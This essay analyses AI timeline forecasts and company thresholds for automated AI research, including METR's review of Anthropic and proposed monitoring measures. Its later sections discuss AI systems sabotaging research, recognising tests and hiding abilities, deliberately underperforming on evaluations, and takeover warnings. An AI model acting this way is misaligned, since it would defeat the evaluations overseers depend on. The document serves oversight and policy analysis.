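*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a company could automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. That was the authors' most likely single year, and their medians were somewhat later, though readers often take 2027 for the median forecast. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland said that the dates had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

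The most likely year and the median year can differ because the distribution is lopsided. A forecaster might give 10 per cent to the years before 2027, 25 per cent to 2027 and a smaller share to each later year. 2027 is then the most likely year, but the median is later because 65 per cent of the probability falls after 2027. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, adds that slow progress can leave forecasters less certain, because the remaining probability spreads over more years.

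The group estimated dates by extrapolating time horizons, allowing for both exponential and super-exponential growth. Lifland originally put the chance of super-exponential growth at 45 per cent, before counting any help from automated research. In June 2025 the blogger titotal challenged these calculations in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, much of the critique concerns the lack of justification for the super-exponential curve. Its author had already set the probability of such growth to about zero when trying out the code.

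Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed to fix several mistakes and awarded titotal $500, but they stood by their main conclusions. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland argued that people can't avoid decisions that depend on AI timelines. Someone choosing whether to go to law school, for example, has to guess whether AI will transform the job market before the degree pays off.

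That is a good reason to publish an uncertain estimate, but it isn't evidence for the shape of the curve. The prospective law student would want to know how much of the probability came from an assumption that the data can't test.

### From time horizons to coding speed

The group has since reduced its reliance on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to predict when a company would have an "Automated Coder", meaning that the company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They add that disagreement about super-exponential growth can lead to vastly different dates.

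Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assume the result grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's August estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The amount above 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

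This calculation has no asymptote, but it depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. If the uplift is actually 1.2, the result is 33 months. If the uplift is 2 but the doubling time is 3.5 months, as the group calculates from Anthropic's staff surveys, the result is 15 months. In the group's full model, the doubling time also shrinks as AI takes over more coding tasks.

A third method uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also changes when a company sells more of its computing power and keeps less for research.

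All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

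Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and changed little in August. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He lowered these to 60 and 80 per cent because the model might be missing something.

### Revisions after METR's report

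Several forecasters changed their views sharply after METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029.

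They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The forecast for AI researchers assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development.

METR's figures imply a surprisingly large 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

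Most of the new dates don't depend on super-exponential growth. If AI's skill at choosing research directions keeps improving at its recent pace, a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in July or September 2027, depending on how the group treats uncertainty. Extrapolating Anthropic's automation records gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Titotal's objection to the 2025 curve therefore doesn't refute these forecasts. But they rely heavily on data from one company and on a guess about how much skill a fully automated researcher needs.

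The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only those runs of the August model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. This is risky because fewer than 400 of the 10,000 runs of Kokotajlo's version would have reached that speed, and many of those would have unusually strong feedback. If a one-time improvement in training methods caused the real speed-up, the surviving runs would still keep accelerating. The median moves later when the group also requires runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

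METR's estimate is uncertain enough to make the result much less surprising. At the low end of its range, where the overall acceleration is 1.3 times, an 80 per cent share would put AI's contribution at only about 1.2 times (1.3 / 1.06). Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year.

Mowshowitz made only minor changes, because he thought the companies' earlier statements had already suggested the same thing. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. Paul Christiano is more alarmed and warns that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

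In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests implied. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company hasn't released comparable detail. Part of the disagreement could therefore come from a real difference between companies, or between models helping researchers and models working without them.

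Scores for *AI 2027* also depend on what people measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to 75 per cent. In February, averaging individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75 per cent.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the February score mostly reflected quantities such as benchmark results and data-centre construction, while the group's estimate of research uplift was only 17 per cent of what the scenario predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Research uplift may have risen quickly, but such a large swing also shows that nobody can measure it well.

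### Experts, platforms and what they predict

Other published forecasts span more than twenty years, partly because they concern different events. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. FRI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also surveyed superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions.

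According to The Decoder, Jack Clark's estimate is for an AI system that builds its own successor with no human involvement. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* includes a similar estimate for full automation of AI research and development. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many people, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". The first requires one system to pass several tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. The tests for the second include a harder conversation test and assembling a model car.

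| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028, previously about 15% |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
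| FRI superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |

Clark and the FRI panel could both be right. An AI system might be able to train its successor while remaining worse than good lawyers or accountants at much of their work. The FRI question also requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, which could happen well after the capability appears.

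The 2050 median is also conditional on the panel reaching this agreement before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. A person who gave both of these estimates would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

The Clark, Metaculus and FRI figures all predate METR's report, so they don't show whether those forecasters would find the report as persuasive as the AI Futures Project did.

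### Interviews with 25 researchers

Surveys can also record why people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits. The split between laboratories and universities mentioned earlier comes from these interviews.

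The team found seven people through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations, so the sample was not random. People who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to agree to discuss it for an hour.

The 14 questions covered how AI would accelerate research, whether companies would keep such systems to themselves, and what the risks and possible safeguards were. Participants were not asked for numerical probabilities. Of the 25 participants, 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about limits on compute.

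The definition given to participants makes their answers hard to apply to the boundary case. It described an intelligence explosion as "exponential growth in AI capabilities" that eventually needs no human intervention. A participant could expect that and still reject super-exponential growth. Before asking whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, the interviewer also asked about *AI 2027*, summarising it for anyone who didn't know it. That order may have led people to judge that particular scenario.

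The counts are rough. In the summary, 17 of 25 people expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced research models for internal use, but in the detailed results, only half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer did. One author developed the categories alone, and the team used Claude to sort some of the answers.

Laboratory researchers said they had watched AI overcome one predicted obstacle after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talk of an intelligence explosion could make someone look like a crackpot. But people who believe in rapid progress may also be drawn to laboratories, and the companies benefit from investors' excitement. We can't tell from the interviews how much of the split between the two groups comes from better information and how much from selection or incentives. Even complete agreement would not be evidence of an intelligence explosion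 if everyone relied on the same mistaken trend.

One person's forecast can also shift by decades while the facts about what is possible stay the same. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that in 1988 Hans Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he predicted it by 2040.

### Forecasting questions for the extreme case

Estimates of how long a fixed amount of progress will take are more useful than a date for AGI, which gives little information about whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards. For example, if a capability index used to rise by 15 points a year, forecasters could estimate how many months each of the next three 15-point gains will take. A forecaster who expects one jump to a faster pace might answer six, six and six, while one who expects continued acceleration might answer six, four and two.

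A forecasting question about time horizons has to specify the type of task and the success rate. Redwood Research published a prediction that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50 per cent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need little originality. That prediction is compatible with the 15-minute tasks in OpenAI's records of its own research, because the two figures concern different work and different success rates.

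Planners also need to ask about the tail of the distribution, where the boundary case lies. Two forecasters with the same median date of 2030 for full automation might put the chance of it happening before 2028 at 5 and 25 per cent. Planners could find this difference by asking each forecaster for that probability, or for the date by which they see a 5 per cent chance of full automation. An average over simulated futures would not help, because a single run that reaches infinity makes the average infinite.

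Such small probabilities are hard to check. Suppose an event has a 4 per cent chance, and one forecaster gives 4 per cent while another gives 1 per cent. It would typically take more than a hundred independent questions like this for the results to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore only indirect evidence about forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

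Conditional questions separate two uncertainties that a single date combines. Forecasters could estimate the chance that a company fully automates AI research by the end of 2028, and then the chance that, if it does, at least three years of earlier progress fit into the following year. Multiplying Redwood Research's 30 per cent for the first by Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent for the second gives a combined chance of about 18 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the two estimates define automation differently.

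A forecast of AI progress that assumes research is automated may reflect other causes of fast progress as well as the effect of automation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains this problem using an example about elections and the economy. Similarly, if companies automate research by 2028, AI research was probably easier than expected, and later progress would probably be fast for the same reason. To isolate the effect of allowing automation, a regulator could ask forecasters to assume that a company has a system able to do all its AI research. They would then estimate a year's progress twice, once if the company uses the system freely and once if people must approve every experiment.

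AI forecasters may eventually help with such questions. They now match the best human forecasters on conventional questions, but about a year before that essay, FRI found them significantly worse on conditional questions.

Most forecasts with distant conditions can't be scored because the conditions aren't met in time. Forecasters could use nearer conditions, for example by estimating how much Anthropic's models will improve in the six months after Claude first leads more than half of the company's research and development. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown should also define what counts as one. Otherwise, if no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, people could argue over whether Anthropic's postponed training run had already broken that condition.

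When a benchmark reaches its limit, a less accurate forecaster can get the better score. Suppose a test can't measure time horizons above 16 hours. One forecaster expects the next model to reach about 20 hours and gives a 60 per cent chance that it will exceed 16. Another expects 200 hours and gives a 95 per cent chance. If the model's true horizon is 20 hours, the testers can report only that it is above 16, so the second forecaster scores better despite having a much less accurate estimate.

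Question writers can reduce this problem by setting a score ceiling in advance and not treating scores above it as evidence for a faster forecast. They can also name a harder replacement test and run several older models on both tests, so that results on one can be related to results on the other. For an index such as the ECI, they should name the models to compare and calculate their scores with the same edition of the index, since adding benchmarks can change old scores.

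Forecasts of concrete achievements have no numerical ceiling, but they can be hard to judge. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten qualitative predictions made that January. The author had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. During a run of new AI proofs, the author decided this prediction was wrong, but later found the case more ambiguous.

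Intermediate predictions let forecasters correct a forecast before its final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6 per cent. It gives Anthropic some credit for making the prediction but criticises the company for not saying what should happen first. Some researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed suggested suitable milestones. One was an AI system that trains a model with 7 billion parameters entirely by itself, even if it rarely succeeds. Another was a system that proposes a new approach to the later stages of training and shows that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters.

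## Thresholds and evaluations for self-improving AI

In their safety policies, the large AI companies promise to take particular precautions when a model or the pace of research reaches a stated threshold.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for automated AI research. According to Zinner, the company can reach it by either of two routes:

- Replacement. One model could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
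- Acceleration. Anthropic observes, or expects, as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace.

The acceleration route also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so more hiring or a bigger computing budget doesn't count by itself. In addition, Anthropic must think that progress would probably speed up further if the trend continued. A pace that doubled once and then stayed level would not qualify, which brings the threshold closer to the boundary case.

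OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI promised to strengthen security at High and to halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards.

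The Critical level is the only one of these thresholds that refers to generation time, but it would be reached late. Before OpenAI could begin to call the acceleration sustained, three months at five times the old pace would already have produced 15 months' worth of progress.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework distinguishes two levels, acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. The framework links both levels to recommended security measures and to a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

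Companies revise these policies often. The changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) include an updated threshold for automated AI research.

### What Anthropic does at its threshold

Under an earlier, stricter rule, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026, partly because competitors might not stop.

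Anthropic now plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are misaligned, and risk reports that outsiders review. Zinner notes that Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them on its own.

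According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met one of its goals in October 2026 when it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The system had to match the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme. But the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it does little to control a model that helps to build its successor.

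In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments. He points out that Anthropic can change it at any time, though he thinks it matters that senior executives and the board can veto big advances in capability.

The timing of the response matters as much as its strength. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic planned to have monitoring of its own AI development and specific protections against theft in place by the time it reached the threshold. In a filing on 10 November, the company announced that it had reached the threshold and was still evaluating the implications.

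### The gap METR found in May

A threshold based on full automation can miss most of an acceleration. METR made this criticism in May 2026, when it reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research.

METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The staff survey had the problems described earlier, and Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any major field. It recommended that future reports include more leading indicators and larger surveys with finer answer options.

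The most serious omission was acceleration before full automation. In the coding example from the section on economic models, AI made a project five times as fast while people still chose every experiment. No test for full automation would detect such a speed-up.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* excludes Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic's argument applied only to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already surpassed, and to less capable models.

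### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

When Anthropic judged in August that it had not reached the threshold, it was less confident than before, as SiliconANGLE reported.

In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

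Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not write its assessment of Anthropic, went further in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. She and her colleagues could both be right, because she was writing in November and Anthropic's models had improved since July.

The verdict also depends on which quantity has to double. METR's 80 per cent estimate, used in the section on measurements, most naturally refers to AI's share of the increase above the old pace. But Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure, so outsiders can't check how METR calculated it.

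On that reading, METR's 1.9-fold pace is the old pace of 1 plus 0.72 from AI (80 per cent of the 0.9 increase) and 0.18 from other causes. The table shows three ways to compare these numbers with a threshold of 2. The last column assumes that AI's share of the increase stays at 80 per cent.

| What has to double | Result at a 1.9-fold pace | Overall pace needed to reach 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace, compared with the old pace | 1.90 | 2.00 |
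| Old pace plus AI's contribution, compared with the old pace | 1.72 | 2.25 |
| Overall pace, compared with today's pace without AI | 1.61 | 2.67 |

Anthropic's policy has wording that supports more than one of these. It requires AI to account for a substantial part of the doubling, though not necessarily all of it, which suggests the first row. But it also requires Anthropic to compare its pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. That suggests the last row if hiring and other changes have raised the expected pace. Anthropic must also compare its pace with the fastest progress it has ever sustained without such help.

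All three results are below 2, but every figure in the last column falls within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace. Even if everyone agreed on the definition, the measurement would be too imprecise to show whether the true figure is below 2.

Anthropic based its own verdict on expectations. In its share prospectus of 26 October, it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In his 5 November reply to METR, carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic's promised report would cover where the company stood against its policy.

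On 9 November, Anthropic judged in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The declaration to investors came a day later. The two statements are compatible because only the first concerns a single model.

An expected doubling is a better trigger than an observed one if the company acts on it, because researchers have already done the work behind a model by the time its benchmark scores appear. But an expected doubling is harder to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

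### What laboratories could measure

Companies and regulators could watch for signs of automated research long before anyone agrees that the pace has doubled. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

Several of these concern what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a laboratory's staff write 1,000 code changes a week and colleagues check 900 of them. AI then raises the number of changes to 4,000, and better tools let people check 1,800. The laboratory checks twice as much as before, but the number of unchecked changes rises from 100 to 2,200, which a measure of capability would not show.

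| Measure | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Growing ability to automate research | Whether staff use that ability; skills beyond coding |
| Trials of people, AI, and both together | Whether people still improve the result | Changes over time, since participants differ |
| Tests that tell AI to sabotage research | How often monitoring catches sabotage | Whether AI would try it without being told |
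| Tests for misaligned behaviour | A tendency to deceive or cheat | Behaviour that models hide when they recognise a test |
| Yearly gains in compute efficiency | Faster progress in algorithms | Whether AI caused it |
| Staff surveys | Which teams AI helps most | The true size of the gain |
| AI's role in major decisions | People handing over choices about training or release | Informal reliance on AI advice |
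| Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing work to checking it | How carefully people check |
| Later searches for faults in AI's work | Errors that got past reviewers | Errors that nobody ever finds |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | A growing need for monitoring | Successful concealment |
| Number and performance of researchers | Fewer people available to do or check research | Automation at a company that keeps hiring |
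| How the company divides its compute | More compute going to AI workers | Whether their work is useful |
| Compute as a share of research spending | A shift from staff to machines | The difference between automation and dearer chips |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Growing autonomy | Actions that break the rules |

The measures are more informative together. If AI takes part in more of the important decisions while reviewers find more faults in its work, the company has reason to worry even if neither number is alarming alone. The company could also compare teams to see whether AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research.

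A single measure can easily mislead. If a laboratory spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff, compute makes up 80 per cent of its research budget. If chips become 50 per cent more expensive and nothing else changes, the share rises to about 86 per cent with no additional automation.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments for the more sensitive measures, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Companies have much less reason to publish how many times an AI system sabotaged an experiment than to publish good test scores, which attract customers and recruits.

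None of the 14 measures directly records generation time, which would be useful to add because it is central to Ord's analysis. A laboratory could report when staff start using each model for research and when they start using the successor it helped to build.

Suppose each generation adds 8 points to a capability index, and successive generations take 6, 5, 4 and 3 months. The pace doubles from 16 to 32 points a year. If each score could be wrong by several points, a single gain would be weak evidence. But a laboratory knows the date of each generation to the day, so the shrinking intervals would be clear by the third or fourth generation.

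Generation times don't show how much each generation improves, and a company could report shorter ones by giving minor updates new names. They can also leave out faster loops, such as an agent that rewrites its own tools between training runs. The company would need to report those changes separately, along with the gain from each.

Modellers have also borrowed the reproduction number from epidemiology. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. A "recursive reproduction number" for AI would compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

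Suppose a new model boosts research by 10 per cent. If the reproduction number is 1.2, the next three cycles bring further boosts of 12, 14.4 and 17.3 per cent. If it is 0.8, they bring 8, 6.4 and 5.1 per cent. The number could therefore rise above 1 before the overall pace had visibly changed, or stay below 1 during very rapid progress if a laboratory were very productive.

This number is hard to estimate because an analyst would need to know how much of each gain came from the previous model. METR faced the same attribution problem at Anthropic. The number also doesn't include how long a cycle takes, and a value of 1.2 is much more urgent if a cycle takes a month than if it takes a year.

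Company-level figures could miss feedback between companies. Suppose each improvement at one company leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its rivals, which copy its methods. If all the companies are alike, each has a reproduction number of 0.7, but the industry's is 1.1. Every company could then truthfully report that it was below the threshold while progress across the industry accelerated.

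### Three kinds of trigger

A company or regulator could act when a model passes a capability test, when the measured pace of progress reaches some level, or when total progress reaches a limit set for the period. These triggers work differently if progress speeds up between reviews.

Suppose a capability index has been rising by 15 points a year, and the pace then starts to double every three months. The company reviews its position every six months, the longest interval Anthropic plans between risk reports.

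| Months since the acceleration began | Pace compared with before | Points gained since then | Points gained over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 times | 5 | 17 |
| 6 | 4 times | 16 | 24 |
| 9 | 8 times | 38 | 42 |
| 12 | 16 times | 81 | 81 |

A trigger based on the measured pace might be set at 30 points of progress over the past year, twice the usual amount. At the six-month review, the company finds 24 points and continues, although research is already four times its original pace. By the next review, it is 16 times the original pace. If the company measured continuously, it would reach the trigger after a little over seven months, with research at about five and a half times the original pace.

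Looking back over three months instead of a year would bring that forward to about four and a half months. But the company would then have to distinguish a gain of 7.5 points from the usual 3.75, which is difficult if scores are uncertain by several points.

A company might set a threshold on a capability test 40 points above the starting level. At the six-month review, its best model is 24 points short. Closing that gap would take more than a year and a half at the old pace, but in this example it takes only about three months. The company can avoid finding out late that a model has crossed the threshold by testing every model before staff use it for research. It also needs a safety margin, so if one generation could add 12 points, the warning level should be at least 12 points below the dangerous one.

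If the company were allowed 10 points every six months, it would have to stop after about four and a half months and wait six weeks for the next period. The limit would apply without anyone having to establish why progress had accelerated. Ord lists monthly limits on capability growth as one possible restriction on RSI.

The weakness of an allowance is that a company learns a model's score only after training it. If one training run adds 20 points, the company has already broken the limit. To avoid this, it would have to use smaller runs to predict the gain and test the model at intervals during training. The limit matters most when methods change quickly, but these predictions become less reliable then.

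A false alarm does the most harm when the required response is to stop training. Under Anthropic's old pledge, wrongly judging that the threshold had been reached could have delayed training while competitors continued. The same mistake would now lead to extra monitoring and security work, much of it useful anyway.

Triggers based on pace are especially likely to respond to the wrong cause. A trigger based only on pace could have fired because of a single new technique, such as the reasoning models behind the acceleration that Epoch AI found. Anthropic's requirement that AI account for part of the doubling reduces this risk, but a company that wants to avoid the trigger could dispute AI's contribution.

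Measurement error could lead a regulator to stop a company that has stayed within its allowance. Suppose a company gains 8 points in a period with an allowance of 10, and the standard error of the measurement is 3 points. The measured gain would exceed 10 about a quarter of the time. The regulator could require a second test before ordering a pause, but a real acceleration would continue in the meantime.

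A company could deliberately lower a model's score on a capability test by giving it poor tools or too few attempts. The model might also perform badly on purpose. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. Independent testers with full access could correct for poor tools, but they would find it harder to prove that a model was hiding an ability.

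A company could most easily avoid a trigger based on pace by disputing the baseline. A gain of 28 points in a year doubles the pace if the old pace was 14 points, but is only a 1.75-fold increase if the company can argue that it was 16. The company could also leave out unreleased models, or keep using benchmarks where its models already score close to the maximum. To prevent this, a regulator would have to fix the baseline, the tests and the rules for including models before the results came in.

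Under an allowance, a company could hold back new methods in one period and use them all at the start of the next. It could also concentrate on abilities that the index barely measures. Skill at improving AI is the obvious choice, because it would make every later allowance easier to use up. Research tasks would therefore need to make up a large share of the index. An auditor inside the company would also have to count each model from the day its training ends, even if the company never releases it.
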